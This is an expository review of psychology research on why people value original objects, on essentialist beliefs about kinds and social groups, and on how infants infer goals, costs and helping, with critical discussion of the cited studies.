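The goblet result could reflect children's knowledge that adults pay more for royal possessions. Market price is a poor explanation of the children's attachment to their toys, however, because nobody pays much for a stranger's old blanket. Together, the two experiments are fairly good evidence that some children value an object's history by about the time they start school. They do not show when this begins, or whether it grows out of infants' tracking of objects.

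Hood and Bloom compare the children's attitude to the adult idea that an object can have an invisible essence, which no machine could copy. This essence would belong to one particular object, unlike the essences that people attribute to whole kinds.

### Sweaters, paintings and moon rocks

Adults might prefer originals because they believe in contagion, the idea that something of a person passes into an object through contact. George Newman, Gil Diesendruck and Paul Bloom found that people more sensitive to contagion have a stronger desire for the belongings of celebrities they admire and a stronger aversion to the belongings of those they dislike. Adults might also value an original for its resale price, its association with someone, or its history, whether or not anyone touched it.

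In *Individualism and the Extended-Self*, Gjersoe, Newman and colleagues (2014) compared objects for which these explanations make different predictions. They asked 241 adults in the United States and India to imagine that physicists had built a perfect duplicating machine. Each person considered one object: a painting by a famous artist, a sweater that had belonged to John F. Kennedy, a dinosaur bone or a moon rock. Participants estimated what the original and the copy were worth, and rated how much they would like to own each and whether it belonged in a museum. The table gives the average of the three answers on a scale from 0 to 100.

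| Object | US, original | US, copy | India, original | India, copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painting | 76 | 39 | 70 | 57 |
| Sweater | 79 | 29 | 60 | 49 |
| Dinosaur bone | 84 | 44 | 73 | 45 |
| Moon rock | 80 | 49 | 76 | 44 |

Contagion from a person cannot explain the moon rock, which Americans and Indians both valued about 30 points above its copy. It also doesn't explain why Americans preferred the original sweater by 50 points and Indians by only 11, a difference that could be due to chance. Gjersoe and colleagues cite evidence that beliefs about contamination are, if anything, stronger in India. In one study, American adults worried mainly about receiving internal organs such as a heart from a bad person, while Indian adults also worried about skin grafts and pacemakers.

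Association through appearance also has trouble explaining why people value Kennedy's sweater more than a perfect copy, because the two look the same. If the association depends on knowing that Kennedy wore the original, it is hard to distinguish from valuing the sweater's history.

Market price is harder to rule out as an explanation. Participants learned what the original was worth before they gave their own estimates, and they could easily guess that collectors pay less for a copy. They tended to want the object more when they estimated a higher price for it, but people may want things because they are expensive. A stricter test would forbid resale and keep the object's origin secret from everyone but its owner.

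Some of the Indian participants might not have known or cared about Kennedy. The researchers therefore ran the study again with 609 people, described the sweater as belonging to the participant's favourite living celebrity, and asked only about monetary value. This time, Indians valued the original sweater above the copy. Americans still put a larger premium on the original sweater and painting than Indians did, and the two groups again did not differ reliably over the bone and the rock.

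Gjersoe and colleagues conclude that Americans care more about objects connected with particular people because American culture is more individualistic. But they did not measure individualism, and two samples of paid online workers could differ in many other ways. The safer conclusion is that people in both countries value some objects for their histories, but differ in how much a famous owner adds to an object's value.

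### Which boat is the original?

The originals discussed so far each have one clear history. In the Ship of Theseus, an ancient puzzle, two ships each have a historical claim to be the original. People replace a ship's planks one by one until none of the old ones remain, and then someone builds a second ship from the old planks. Philosophers have disagreed about which ship is the original, and about whether there is an answer.

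In *The Ship of Theseus Puzzle*, Rose, Machery and colleagues (2020) gave a version of the puzzle to 2,722 people in 22 countries. In their version, John built a rowboat called Drifter thirty years ago and has since replaced every plank. Last month, he assembled the old planks into a second boat, following his original plans. He has promised to lend Drifter to two friends, who disagree about which boat that is. Of the 2,426 people who passed a comprehension check, 64% said Drifter was the boat that John had repaired over the years.

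In Italy, 82% chose the repaired boat, while Mongolians split evenly. Among the Nasa, an indigenous people of Colombia, 71% chose the boat made of old planks. So did 63% of a Bedouin sample in Israel, but that sample of 38 people was too small to distinguish the result from an even split. Rose and colleagues suggest that people in traditional societies may give more weight to material and people in industrialised ones more weight to form, but two small groups are weak evidence for this. People within the same country also disagreed widely, and those on both sides were about 79% certain on average. Those who did best on a test of reflective thinking were more divided (58% chose the repaired boat) than those who did worst (76%).

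Rose and colleagues infer that the ordinary concept of persistence contains two criteria, continuity of form and continuity of matter, and that people differ in how they weigh them. *How to Test the Ship of Theseus* (Campdelacreu, García-Moya and colleagues, 2020) objects that the data do not bear on whether the case is a real puzzle. Dranseika's *Two Ships of Theseus* explains the objection: disagreement between readers does not show that any one reader feels torn. Participants also had to pick one boat and could not answer "both" or "neither".

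The disagreement matters for values even if each person feels sure. As with the cloud that splits, knowing where every part went does not settle the question. People may be using the same name for different variables, one that tracks the planks and another that tracks the boat through its repairs.

The study did not measure which boat people would rather keep. John's friends could take either boat for an afternoon's outing. But if a fire broke out and John shouted to a neighbour to save Drifter, the neighbour might save the boat John did not mean.

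## Hidden essences of natural and social kinds

People attribute hidden properties to whole kinds as well as to particular blankets and goblets. If a zookeeper dyed a tiger grey and trained it to eat hay, most people would still call it a tiger, though they might struggle to say what makes it one. Psychological essentialism is the theory that people assume the members of some kinds share a hidden property, or essence, that makes them what they are and causes their typical features. (The belief in a true self is similar, but it concerns one person and not a kind.)

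The theory is about people's beliefs, so it could be true even if no kind had an essence. Some kinds do have something like an essence, such as gold, whose atoms all have 79 protons. But tigers vary genetically, and a cub with a new mutation is still a tiger. As the psychologist Susan Gelman explains in *Childhood Essentialism* (2025), species differ because of how populations interbreed, not because of a property that every member carries. Races are even further from having an essence. Yet most Americans in a survey she cites agreed with the false claim that two people of the same race are always more similar genetically than two people of different races.

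Medin and Ortony (1989), in *Psychological essentialism*, proposed that a concept such as "tiger" can contain an essence placeholder. Someone with this concept believes that something makes a tiger a tiger, even if they don't know what it is, and may expect zoologists to know or to find out. When people don't know what the essence is, it is a latent variable that they can describe only by its effects, such as a tiger's stripes.

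Communities fill the placeholder in different ways. *Ancestry inferences from DNA testing results* (Kampourakis and Fux, 2025) describes a study in Brazil in which children and adults heard about a calf that grew up among pigs. Both groups tended to say it would grow up to be a cow. They then heard that a doctor had replaced all its blood with blood from the pig that raised it. Adults still said it would be a cow, but most children now said it would be a pig. In a similar study in the United States, children of the Menominee, a Native American people, were more likely than their European American neighbours to accept that new blood could change an animal's kind. The Menominee decide tribal membership by "blood quantum", the proportion of a person's documented ancestors who were fully Native American. In many Western societies, people now fill the placeholder with DNA.

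### Skunks, calves and apple seeds

Researchers study beliefs about essences by changing an animal's appearance or upbringing and asking people what the animal is or how it will turn out. They can't just ask people to describe an essence, because people may have no idea what it is.

In work published in 1989, Frank Keil told children about a skunk that surgery and dye had made to look like a raccoon. Preschoolers tended to say it was now a raccoon, whereas second graders said it was a skunk that only looked like a raccoon. Keil also showed young children pictures of one animal gradually turning into another, such as a lion into a tiger. They seldom said an animal was both, and they saw the change of kind happen between one picture and the next.

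Adults can be less decided. Lance Rips asked adults about a birdlike creature that fell into toxic waste and came to look like an insect, but still had normal, birdlike offspring. On a scale from 1 (insect) to 10 (bird), they gave it 3.5 for what it resembled and 6.5 for what it was. They evidently classified it by more than resemblance, but 6.5 is only one point above the midpoint.

Gelman and Wellman (1991), in *Insides and essences*, suspected that Keil's task, in which children had to choose between two animals, was too hard for preschoolers. They asked 31 children aged 4 to 6 simpler questions about seven things with important insides, such as a dog, an egg and a car. For example, they asked whether a dog without its blood and bones would still be a dog, and whether it could still bark. They asked the same questions about a dog that had only lost its fur or stood up.

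| What happened to the object | Answers that it was no longer the same kind of thing | Answers that it no longer worked as before |
|---|---|---|
| It lost its insides | 72% | 92% |
| It lost its outer layer | 35% | 29% |
| It moved | 12% | 15% |

When the objects were containers, such as a jar of jam, children said that neither insides nor outsides mattered much. The children understood that hidden parts can be important, but they could understand this without believing in essences. Even someone who doesn't believe in essences would expect a dog with no blood or bones to be unable to bark, and 65% of children said that a car without its motor was no longer a car.

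Children's judgments about innate potential are closer to what the theory predicts. Gelman and Wellman told 25 children aged 4 and 5 about young animals growing up with another species, such as Edith, a calf who lived with pigs and never saw another cow. They asked whether Edith would moo or oink, and whether her tail would be straight or curly. Children mostly chose the birth species' trait. They did so more often for behaviour than for physical features, for which the rate was 67% (guessing would give 50%).

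The children may have answered with whatever they associated with the word "cow". To check, Gelman and Wellman asked 12 other children which features the baby animals already had. These children attributed the adult behaviours to the babies 87% of the time, so the answers about mooing may have had little to do with potential. They attributed the adult physical features to the babies only 40% of the time, which Gelman and Wellman took as evidence that children expected those features to develop later. But the 40% is hard to compare with the 67%, because the 40% came from yes-or-no questions and the 67% from a choice between two answers.

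The experiment with seeds is more convincing, because the experimenter never named the seed's kind. She said only that it came from, for example, an apple, and that someone planted it in a flowerpot with flowers. Older 4-year-olds and young 5-year-olds predicted the plant from the seed's origin in 6 out of 7 cases on average. Among younger 4-year-olds, seven were almost always right and five were almost always wrong, perhaps because those five did not yet know what seeds are.

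### Mongols and Kazakhs

In the switched-at-birth task, a baby is born to one couple and grows up with another, and participants predict which couple the child will take after. Participants can predict some similarities to the birth parents without believing in an essence, because children inherit hair colour and some of their temperament. The task is more informative about belief in essences when participants predict learned traits, such as customs.

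In *Are Ethnic Groups Biological "Species" to the Human Brain?* (2001), the anthropologist Francisco Gil-White asked Torguuds, a Mongol group of herders and townspeople in western Mongolia, about the ethnicity of an adopted child. In one version of the story, a Kazakh couple gives a baby to a Mongol couple, and the child learns Mongol language and customs, never meets a Kazakh and never hears of the adoption. In the other version, the baby is Mongol and the adopters are Kazakh. Gil-White asked 59 people about the first version and 41 about the second, and most said that the child had the birth parents' ethnicity. He could largely rule out race and class as explanations because the Torguuds' Kazakh neighbours herd the same animals, look much like them and have no higher or lower social rank.

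They might have meant only that ethnicity is a matter of ancestry, since the Mongolian word for an ethnic group comes from the word for "root". So Gil-White asked 23 people who had classified the Mongol child by descent how she would behave. Seventeen said she would behave somewhat like a Mongol, although she had never knowingly met one. This is better evidence that they believed in an essence, but we can't infer much from it about Torguuds in general, because he asked only people who had already classified her by descent.

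He also told 14 people the same story about two Torguud clans. They found the question confusing at first and kept talking about the parents' individual characters, but once they understood it, all 14 said the child would be exactly like the adoptive clan. A general belief in heredity would not explain why they treated clans and ethnic groups differently.

Most Kazakhs whom Gil-White asked alone said that the child would be a Kazakh if she was brought up as a Muslim. But at a party, several young men insisted that a convert who did everything like a Kazakh would still not be a real one, and one pointed to his chest and said, "You are different inside." Gil-White's Torguud guide also held that customs make the person. Yet he thought that only someone with a parent from the Uryankhai, a neighbouring people, could learn to cast Uryankhai curses. When Gil-White pointed out the contradiction,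 the guide was embarrassed, and he later changed his view about the curses. These conversations suggest that people can explicitly reject an essence and still reason as if there were one, though Gil-White sometimes supplied the word "inside" himself.

Gil-White proposes that evolution adapted a mental system for thinking about species to handle ethnic groups as well. In *Do We Need a Device to Acquire Ethnic Concepts?*, Adam Hochman questions the need for such a system. Gelman also doubts that essentialism begins with biology, because young children expect hidden similarities among samples of gold or salt, and essentialise gender as early as they do animals. She thinks essentialism arises when several more general habits of thought, such as assuming that everything has a cause and paying attention to an object's history, apply to the same category.

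### Which groups people essentialise

People in very different societies essentialise animals, but they vary much more in which social groups they essentialise. Children in the United States and Israel both essentialised gender more than occupation. With age, they essentialised race more in the United States and less in Israel. In Northern Ireland, 8- to 10-year-olds essentialised the difference between Catholics and Protestants, mainly if they attended religiously segregated schools. *Cultural context shapes essentialist beliefs about religion* describes a switched-at-birth study with 350 Jewish and Christian children and adults. Five-year-olds from both backgrounds were open to the idea that religion is inborn, and the two groups diverged only as they got older.

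Children do not simply copy adults, though. Among the Vezo of Madagascar, adults define their own group by its work and religion, yet children treated the difference between the Vezo and another group, the Karany, as inborn. They usually did not treat the difference between the Vezo and the neighbouring Masikoro that way. Family experience also seems to affect essentialist thinking. Among 4- to 8-year-olds in a 2025 study that Gelman describes, those who were adopted or conceived with a donor were one-third as likely to give essentialist answers as the others.

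The Developing Belief Network, a consortium that studies how children learn about religion, plans a much wider comparison. *The development and diversity of religious cognition and behavior* (Weisman, Ghossainy and colleagues, 2024) describes its first round of interviews, with children aged 4 to 10 from 39 cultural and religious groups in 17 countries. *Working across religions, cultures, settings, and development* (Williams-Gant, Weisman and colleagues, 2025) describes a second round in 41 settings. One planned analysis will compare how much children essentialise religion, gender and wealth. The network presented early findings on how children sort themselves and others by religion at a conference of the child-development society SRCD, but children can do this without believing in essences.

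Language helps children work out which groups to essentialise. Parents rarely say that a group has an essence, but they often use generics, which are statements about a kind as a whole, such as "Girls wear pink". Generics are hard to refute because they allow exceptions. "Birds lay eggs" sounds true even though male birds don't. In experiments, Marjorie Rhodes and colleagues found that hearing generics about an unfamiliar social group made people more likely to essentialise it. Gelman reports that this happens even when the generic contradicts a stereotype, because talking about "girls" rather than "this girl" suggests that girls are an important kind. If so, a parent who says "Girls are good at maths" may strengthen the belief that boys and girls differ deep down.

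Labels can have a similar effect. Children aged 5 to 7 thought a girl's habit would last longer if she was called "a carrot-eater" than if they were told she "eats carrots whenever she can". In another study, children lost interest in science sooner when adults asked them to "be scientists" than to "do science". Gelman thinks that children are already inclined to essentialise some categories and learn which ones from labels and generics. She does not think that such language creates essentialism.

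### Explanations without essences

Vladimir Sloutsky and colleagues offer a simpler explanation of why children generalise from labels. In a typical experiment, children learn one fact about a flamingo and another about a bat, then decide which is true of a blackbird that looks like the bat. They tend to choose the flamingo's fact if they hear that the flamingo and the blackbird are both birds. Sloutsky suggests that the shared word makes the two animals seem more alike. His team taught children new categories that depended on the ratio of an animal's buttons to its fingers, then tested them without using the labels. The children generalised mostly by appearance. Gelman replies that this rule was strange and difficult, and that children do use category membership when the categories are clearer. Neither labels nor appearance can explain the seed results well, because the seeds had no label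 and did not look like either plant.

The philosopher Michael Strevens accepts that people look beyond appearances but doubts that they posit essences. He argues that they need only believe in causal laws about kinds, such as that being a skunk causes an animal to have a stripe and to smell. On the essentialist account, people also believe that being a skunk means having some further property that causes the stripe and the smell. Both accounts predict that people will judge a dyed skunk to still be a skunk and expect Edith to moo.

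The two accounts might differ over what happens if someone moves the essence. The Brazilian children who thought new blood could turn a calf into a pig seem to have believed in something that a doctor could transfer, as do the 6- and 7-year-olds in another study who thought a child with a pig's heart would be slightly more likely to enjoy rolling in mud. But Strevens could say that these children believe in causal laws about blood and hearts. Adults in the blood studies rejected the change of kind, so the case for a separate essence in adult thought is weaker. On either account, people posit a latent variable, because nobody can tell by looking whether a dyed animal is a skunk.

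Essentialism may also be several beliefs rather than one. Nick Haslam and colleagues asked 40 students to rate 40 social categories on nine features of essentialism. The ratings formed two clusters. One concerned how natural, fixed and sharply bounded a category seemed, and the other concerned how alike its members seemed and how much membership revealed about them. A person may therefore think that a group is natural without thinking that its members are all alike. Children separate such beliefs too, since first graders who learn that a trait is inborn do not conclude that it can't change.

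David Rose and Shaun Nichols accept that people posit essences but think people take a thing's essence to be its purpose. On their view, people think of a bee as an animal whose purpose is to make honey rather than as an animal with bee DNA. In their experiments, people tended to judge what kind of animal an altered animal was by whether its purpose had changed.

Alternatively, people may treat the purpose as evidence of something hidden. Suppose someone thinks a strange insect has a 50% chance of having a bee's inner nature. She also thinks that 90% of insects with that nature make honey, but only 5% of those without it do. If she sees the insect make honey, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.025), or about 95%, that it has a bee's nature. She would classify it by what it does, even though she thinks its inner nature is what makes it a bee. To separate the two explanations,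 researchers would have to change the purpose while holding the inner nature fixed, and participants would have to believe it was fixed.

### Is water H₂O?

In 1994, Barbara Malt tested essentialism on what seems an easy case for it, water, whose chemical formula most educated people know. People did not seem to call a liquid water because of how much H₂O they thought it contained. They thought that most liquids they would not call water were more than half H₂O, and their estimates for these liquids overlapped with those for kinds of water. How typical a kind of water seemed depended more on its importance in human life than on its H₂O content.

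Barbara Abbott replied that people may regard coffee as water with something added, and call it "coffee" because that is more informative. Paul Bloom suggested that water is a hybrid concept, partly a natural substance and partly something people define by its use.

Malt had wondered whether chemists would answer differently. *Water Is and Is Not H2O, Depending on Who You Ask* (Mazzuca, Arcovito and colleagues, 2025) compared Italian chemists with laypeople in five experiments, most of which followed Malt's. Participants first estimated how much H₂O various liquids contain.

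| Group | Average estimate for kinds of water | Average estimate for other liquids |
|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 69% | 51% |
| Chemists | 96% | 68% |

The other liquids, which included tea and juice, actually contained about 76% H₂O on average. Laypeople's estimates of H₂O content were unrelated to how typical they found a kind of water, but its importance in human life correlated strongly with typicality (0.87). Importance was also the best predictor of chemists' typicality ratings (0.80), and adding H₂O content improved the prediction only slightly.

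Chemists and laypeople differed most clearly when they judged sentences. The two groups were equally willing to say that something like pond water is "a type of water", but chemists were more likely to accept that it is "only partly water" or "mostly, but not entirely water". Chemists seem to have both an everyday concept of water and a chemical one, and to use whichever suits the question, which fits Bloom's suggestion.

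These results count against the idea that laypeople define water by its percentage of H₂O, but they are weaker evidence against a placeholder, the belief that water has some hidden nature. Laypeople's average estimate of H₂O content was at most 82% for every kind of water, even distilled water, which is almost pure H₂O. People who know so little about what water contains could still believe that it has a hidden nature. Edouard Machery and colleagues tested this more directly in ten countries by describing a newly discovered liquid that looked, smelled and tasted exactly like water but had a different chemical structure. Indonesians and Indians gave fewer essentialist answers than Americans did about this liquid, but more about lemons that an explosion had changed into something like oranges. More educated people gave more essentialist answers, particularly about the liquid, so schooling may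 teach people to treat chemical structure as the essence of water.

### Naturalness, purity, lineage and belonging

Most people would probably accept a substitute for water if it did everything water does. They are often less willing to accept substitutes when they value naturalness, purity, lineage or belonging to a group.

When people learn that a trait has a genetic cause, they tend to see it as more natural and therefore more morally acceptable. They may also prefer natural products to identical artificial ones. For example, a shopper might pay more for natural vanillin, the main flavouring in vanilla, than for synthetic vanillin with the same molecules. She may care about how each was made, which is a real difference, but if she thinks the powder itself contains some naturalness, she is paying for a property it doesn't have.

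People who care about purity often treat a bad essence as a contaminant, a little of which can spoil a great deal of something else. Gil-White suggests that this is why one-eighth Jewish "blood" could count for more than seven-eighths German "blood" in Germany. Biological inheritance doesn't work this way, since a person inherits no more from a Jewish great-grandparent than from any other.

DNA tests can make beliefs about lineage seem scientific. In one study, researchers used 12 genetic markers to assign everyone in a large dataset to one of four world regions, but only after excluding people from the Americas with mixed ancestry. Kampourakis and Fux warn that test-takers may confuse evidence of group membership with what makes someone a member. A marker common in one region can indicate where a person's ancestors lived without making that person a member of an ethnic group.

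Beliefs about belonging also affect what people want from others. Adults who essentialised social categories more strongly were more likely to support policies that reinforce group boundaries, even after researchers accounted for their conservatism and religiosity. Some of these policies, such as single-sex classrooms, were meant to help a group. Essentialism can also reduce prejudice, for example when people decide that someone was born with a stigmatised trait and did not choose it.

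This evidence mostly concerns how people classify others and what policies they support, so it doesn't establish that they value the essence itself. The Torguuds identified the adopted child's ethnicity, but Gil-White did not ask whether they would object to her marrying their son. If they objected, they might be worried about what their relatives would say. A better test would describe a woman who lived and died as a Kazakh without anyone discovering her birth origins, and ask the Torguuds whether it would still have been better for their son to marry someone else.

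If people do value such essences, these are the clearest cases of valuing a latent variable that may correspond to nothing. The owner of the swapped ring, by contrast, cares about a real history, and someone who wants tigers to survive cares about real populations, which exist whether or not tigers share an essence. Lineage is harder to assess because it combines real ancestry, which a genealogist can trace, with an imagined nature, such as the Mongol nature a child is thought to inherit from Mongol ancestors.

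People may not notice the difference, because the two go together in ordinary life and separate only over many generations. Gil-White asked how long the adopted Mongol child's descendants in the male line would have to marry Kazakhs before they became Kazakhs themselves. Of the eight essentialists he asked, four said they never would. Yet after ten generations, the adopted child would be one of about a thousand ancestors from that generation, and the descendants would have inherited very little of the child's DNA.

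## Agents, goals and helping in infancy

People suppose that a tiger's essence lasts as long as the tiger does, but a goal may last only a minute, so observers have to keep inferring goals from what others do. When a woman walks around a puddle towards a bus stop, a passer-by can see her path and the puddle but has to infer that she is trying to catch a bus. Infants seem to make a simple version of this inference. They represent a goal as an end state that explains a path, because the path is a sensible way to get there given the obstacles.

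The principle of rational action, which Csibra and Gergely (1998) describe in *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, is that an end state explains an action only if the action is the most reasonable available way to bring it about. For example, getting to the other side explains why a chicken walks straight across a road, but not why it zigzags across an empty one.

### Reaching for a toy

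In 1998, Amanda Woodward published what became the standard test of whether infants attribute goals to people. Infants watched an actor reach for one of two toys until they lost interest. Woodward then swapped the toys, and the actor reached either to the old place for the other toy or to the new place for the same toy. Infants aged 6 and 9 months looked longer when the actor reached for the other toy (recounted in Woo, 2023, *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*). If they had noticed only the arm's movement, they should have found the reach to the new place more surprising. Five-month-olds showed a weaker version of the effect. Infants did not respond this way when an inanimate object about the size of an arm touched the toy.

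Csibra (2003), in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*, objects that infants might link the hand with the toy without understanding that the actor reached in order to get it. An actor who takes a bear and leaves a ball may also be avoiding the ball, but Feiman, Carey and Cushman (2015) point out that researchers usually assumed infants would see such a choice as approaching the bear. Avoidance cannot be the whole explanation, because Hernik and Southgate (2012), in *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers*, found that infants expected an agent to keep pursuing its earlier goal when a new option appeared, even though they had never seen the agent choose between the two.

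### The needless jump

Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues (1995), in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, tested whether infants connect an action to its end state. In their animation, a small circle repeatedly jumped over a rectangle to reach a large circle. The experimenters then removed the rectangle, and the small circle either jumped or took a straight path that the infants had never seen. Twelve-month-olds looked longer at the jump, which was familiar but now unnecessary. In a control version, the rectangle never blocked the path, so the jump was unnecessary from the start, and infants did not look longer at it in the test.

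Later experiments found the same expectation at 9 months, and Liu and Spelke (2017) found it at 6 months. They note that infants in the control version might have stopped making predictions about an agent that seemed irrational. But to do that, infants would still have to notice that the jump was inefficient.

Infants can also use the principle to infer what they have not seen. Csibra describes an animation in which a large ball chased a small one. The small ball slipped through a narrow gap, while the large one had to go around. Although 12-month-olds never saw the large ball catch the small one, they looked longer if the large ball still took the detour after the gap had widened. In another animation, a ball jumped over something behind a screen. When the screen came away, 12-month-olds looked longer at an empty space than at an obstacle. The infants had inferred an obstacle because it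 would explain the jump, although nothing in physics required one.

Imitation provides evidence that does not depend on looking times. Most 14-month-olds who watched a woman switch on a light by touching it with her forehead later did the same. Only a minority copied her if she was holding a blanket around her shoulders with her hands. The infants apparently understood that, in that case, she had used her head only because her hands were busy.

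### Before infants can reach

Infants might learn from their own reaching, which begins at about 4 to 5 months, that people act efficiently. In some experiments, 3-month-olds spent a few minutes wearing sticky mittens that let them pick up soft toys. Afterwards they treated other people's reaches as directed at the toys, whereas untrained infants did not. The trained infants attributed goals only to people who wore the same mittens and touched the same toys, but they expected efficient reaches after a barrier was gone even though their training had involved no barriers.

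*Origins of the concepts cause, cost, and goal in prereaching infants* (Liu, Brooks and Spelke, 2019) reports five experiments with 152 untrained 3-month-olds. The infants watched videos of a person reaching over a barrier to a ball. The barrier was then removed, and the person reached for the ball either directly or along the same curved path as before. When the person wore a glove and picked up the ball, infants looked about equally at the curved reach (18.0 seconds) and the straight one (16.8 seconds). When the hand was bare, they looked slightly longer at the curved reach (9.7 seconds) than at the straight one (8.0 seconds).

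The result was clearer when the person only touched the ball, which then lit up. Infants looked for 15.4 seconds at the curved reach and 12.4 at the straight one. When the barrier had always stood behind the ball, out of the person's way, they looked slightly longer at the straight reach. They also didn't look longer at the curved reach when the hand stopped just short of the ball and the light came on half a second later. A preregistered replication confirmed that infants looked longer at the inefficient, curved reach when the hand touched the ball, but not when there was a gap and a delay.

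Three-month-olds therefore seem to expect people to act efficiently when they can see a person cause a change by contact. Liu and colleagues suggest that lifting is harder for them to understand because they cannot see the ball's weight or the force of the grip. The infants could not yet perform any of these actions, so they had not learned to expect efficiency by reaching for things themselves, though they might have learned it by watching other people.

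### What a goal is worth

Knowing how much someone wants each of two things helps predict which one they will choose. In *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017) asked whether infants can infer how much an agent wants something from how hard it is willing to work for it. In their first experiment, a round character jumped over a low barrier to reach a square character but refused to jump over a medium barrier. It jumped over a medium barrier to reach a triangle but refused to jump over a high one.

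Suppose the three barriers take 1, 2 and 3 units of effort to jump, and the round character jumps only when the goal is worth more than the effort. Reaching the square must be worth between 1 and 2 units, and reaching the triangle between 2 and 3. In the test, both targets stood on level ground at the same distance. Infants looked longer when the round character went to the square, which suggests that they expected it to prefer the triangle. The character had approached and refused both targets equally often, so infants could not have learned this from frequency alone.

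A jump over a higher barrier takes more effort, but it is also longer and faster. Liu and colleagues therefore ran two more experiments, one with ramps and one with gaps, and tested 80 infants in all.

| Obstacle | What made it costlier | Looking when the agent chose the square | Looking when the agent chose the triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier | Height | 28.4 s | 21.8 s |
| Ramp | Steepness | 30.9 s | 27.1 s |
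| Gap | Width | 23.1 s | 17.5 s |

The ramps controlled for the distance and speed of travel, so infants could not have relied on those alone. But a steeper ramp, like a taller barrier, takes the agent higher. Height could not explain the results with gaps, because every jump across a gap reached the same height. The effort required can explain all three results, which no single visible feature of the path can do. A single abstract variable for effort is therefore a simpler explanation of what infants use than a separate rule for each obstacle.

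This evidence is not conclusive, because each infant saw only one kind of obstacle. Infants with a separate rule for each kind would have passed too. A stricter experiment would have the agent cross a wide gap for one target and climb a gentle ramp for the other, so that infants had to compare the two costs. However, Liu and colleagues compared several computational models, and only the one with abstract costs and rewards accounted for both their results and those of earlier studies. They propose that infants use inverse planning, which means working backwards from an action to the goals and costs that would have led a rational agent to choose it.

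The experiments also leave open what kind of cost infants represent, which could be the effort an agent feels or the physical force it needs. Infants may also count other costs. *Dangerous Ground* (Liu, Pepe and colleagues, 2022) reports that 1-year-olds are sensitive to the danger an agent faces, even when the agent always succeeds.

### Goals with and without minds

An adult might say that the jumping circle wants to reach the other circle and thinks the rectangle is solid. The mentalist reading of these experiments is that infants also attribute desires and beliefs to the circle. Csibra and Gergely favour a teleological reading, in which infants consider only the action, the real obstacles and the end state, without attributing mental states to the agent. Both had worked on the 1995 study, which described infants as taking the "intentional stance", Daniel Dennett's term for predicting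 behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires.

The two readings make different predictions only when the agent is mistaken or pretending. Suppose someone removes the rectangle while the small circle is looking away. An infant who considers only the real obstacles should expect the circle to go straight ahead, but an infant who attributes beliefs should expect it to jump. There is some evidence that infants take beliefs into account. *Moderated Online Data-Collection for Developmental Research* reports an experiment in which infants' preference between two helpful rabbits depended on where the rabbits thought a toy was. However, researchers disagree about infants' understanding of false beliefs in general.

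Autistic children often do badly on tests that require them to attribute mental states such as beliefs. Csibra and Gergely predicted in 1998 that these children would still pass tests of attributing goals, and Csibra later cited studies in which autistic people attributed goals to animated shapes much as typical children did. This suggests that people can attribute goals without relying on the abilities that belief tests measure, though it does not establish that infants do so.

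The experiments on effort are harder to explain without mental states, because how much the round character values the triangle is not part of the physical scene, as barriers and end states are. Still, an infant might think that the triangle is just a good thing to reach. *Pro-social cognition* gives an example of this kind of explanation, in which Max takes an umbrella because getting wet is unpleasant, with no mention of what Max wants or believes. Infants who think this way should expect a newcomer to prefer the triangle too, but not if they think the round character has its own preference. Liu and colleagues showed infants only one character making choices, so their results fit either possibility.

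### Helpers and hinderers

Someone who can tell what others are trying to do can also tell who is helping them. In 2007, J. Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed 6- and 10-month-olds a character that tried and failed to climb a hill. A helper pushed it up and a hinderer pushed it down. Given a choice, infants preferred the helper. Unlike longer looking at an inefficient jump, this preference seemed to show that infants care whether others reach their goals. The study started a large body of research on whether people evaluate others' behaviour before they can talk.

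Later replications had mixed results, so Hamlin and many other researchers organised a much larger one. In *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, Lucca, Yuen and colleagues (2024) report that 37 laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months and included 567 in the analysis. Of those who saw the helper and hinderer, 49.34% chose the helper. In a control version, the characters pushed an inanimate object up or down the hill, and 55.85% of infants chose the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from 50% or from the other.

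Even if only half of the 567 infants saw the helper and hinderer, the margin of error would be about six percentage points either way. So if infants of this age do prefer the helper in the hill scenario, the preference is probably small. The laboratories excluded a large share of the infants they tested, but those exclusions are unlikely to have hidden a preference as strong as the original study suggested.

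Infants may prefer helpers in other scenarios. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (Woo, Tsang and Hamlin, 2026) cites meta-analyses that found an overall preference for helpful characters even after including failed replications. Such averages can be too high if successful studies are more likely to be published, so the large preregistered study is better evidence for the hill scenario. In the paper's first experiment, 11-month-olds looked more at a puppet that returned a lost ball than at one that took it away. But when one puppet acted out of character on the last of five occasions, only one of the preregistered analyses found a preference for the more helpful puppet. When the exception came first, infants showed no sign of a preference.

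The large replication undermines the claim that infants prefer helpers by the middle of their first year. The evidence that infants represent goals still stands, because it comes from what they expect agents to do rather than which agents they like. An infant may understand that a character is trying to reach the top of a hill without preferring another character that helps it up.

### What infants think helping is

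Adults can think of helping as acting to raise someone else's utility, either by making her goal easier to reach or by increasing her reward. A helper's goal is more complicated than an ordinary goal because it refers to the other person's goal. In *Young Children’s Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent’s Utility*, Schlingloff-Nemecz, Pomiechowska and colleagues (2025) tested whether 12-month-olds understand helping this way. Infants watched a helper clear a short path to a strawberry for another character, which otherwise had to take a longer route. In one test, the helper removed either an obstacle in the other character's way or one that made no difference.

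The 24 infants looked at the two events for about the same time (16.4 seconds when the help was useful and 15.9 when it was not). The data were about nine times as probable if there was no real difference as if there was one. A similar experiment, in which the helper opened either a shorter or a longer path, was inconclusive. Yet infants who saw the same introduction looked much longer when the character that received help took a needless detour (17.3 seconds) than when it went straight to the strawberry (10.0). They evidently understood what that character was trying to do, but they showed no sign of understanding the help as making its task easier.

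Three-year-olds did somewhat better. When 64 of them watched two characters move rocks, they usually identified the one that had shortened a third character's path as the helper. They were right 64% of the time when the other character had blocked the path, and 61% when it had done something irrelevant. But when the children chose which of two rocks to move, they did not reliably clear the shorter path. Perhaps they thought either choice would help, since the character could not reach an apple until one of the rocks moved.

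Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues also mention a study in which 3-year-olds failed to predict that an agent would take an efficient path. This is puzzling if infants already expect efficiency. Looking longer at an inefficient action after it happens may be less demanding than comparing possible actions in advance.

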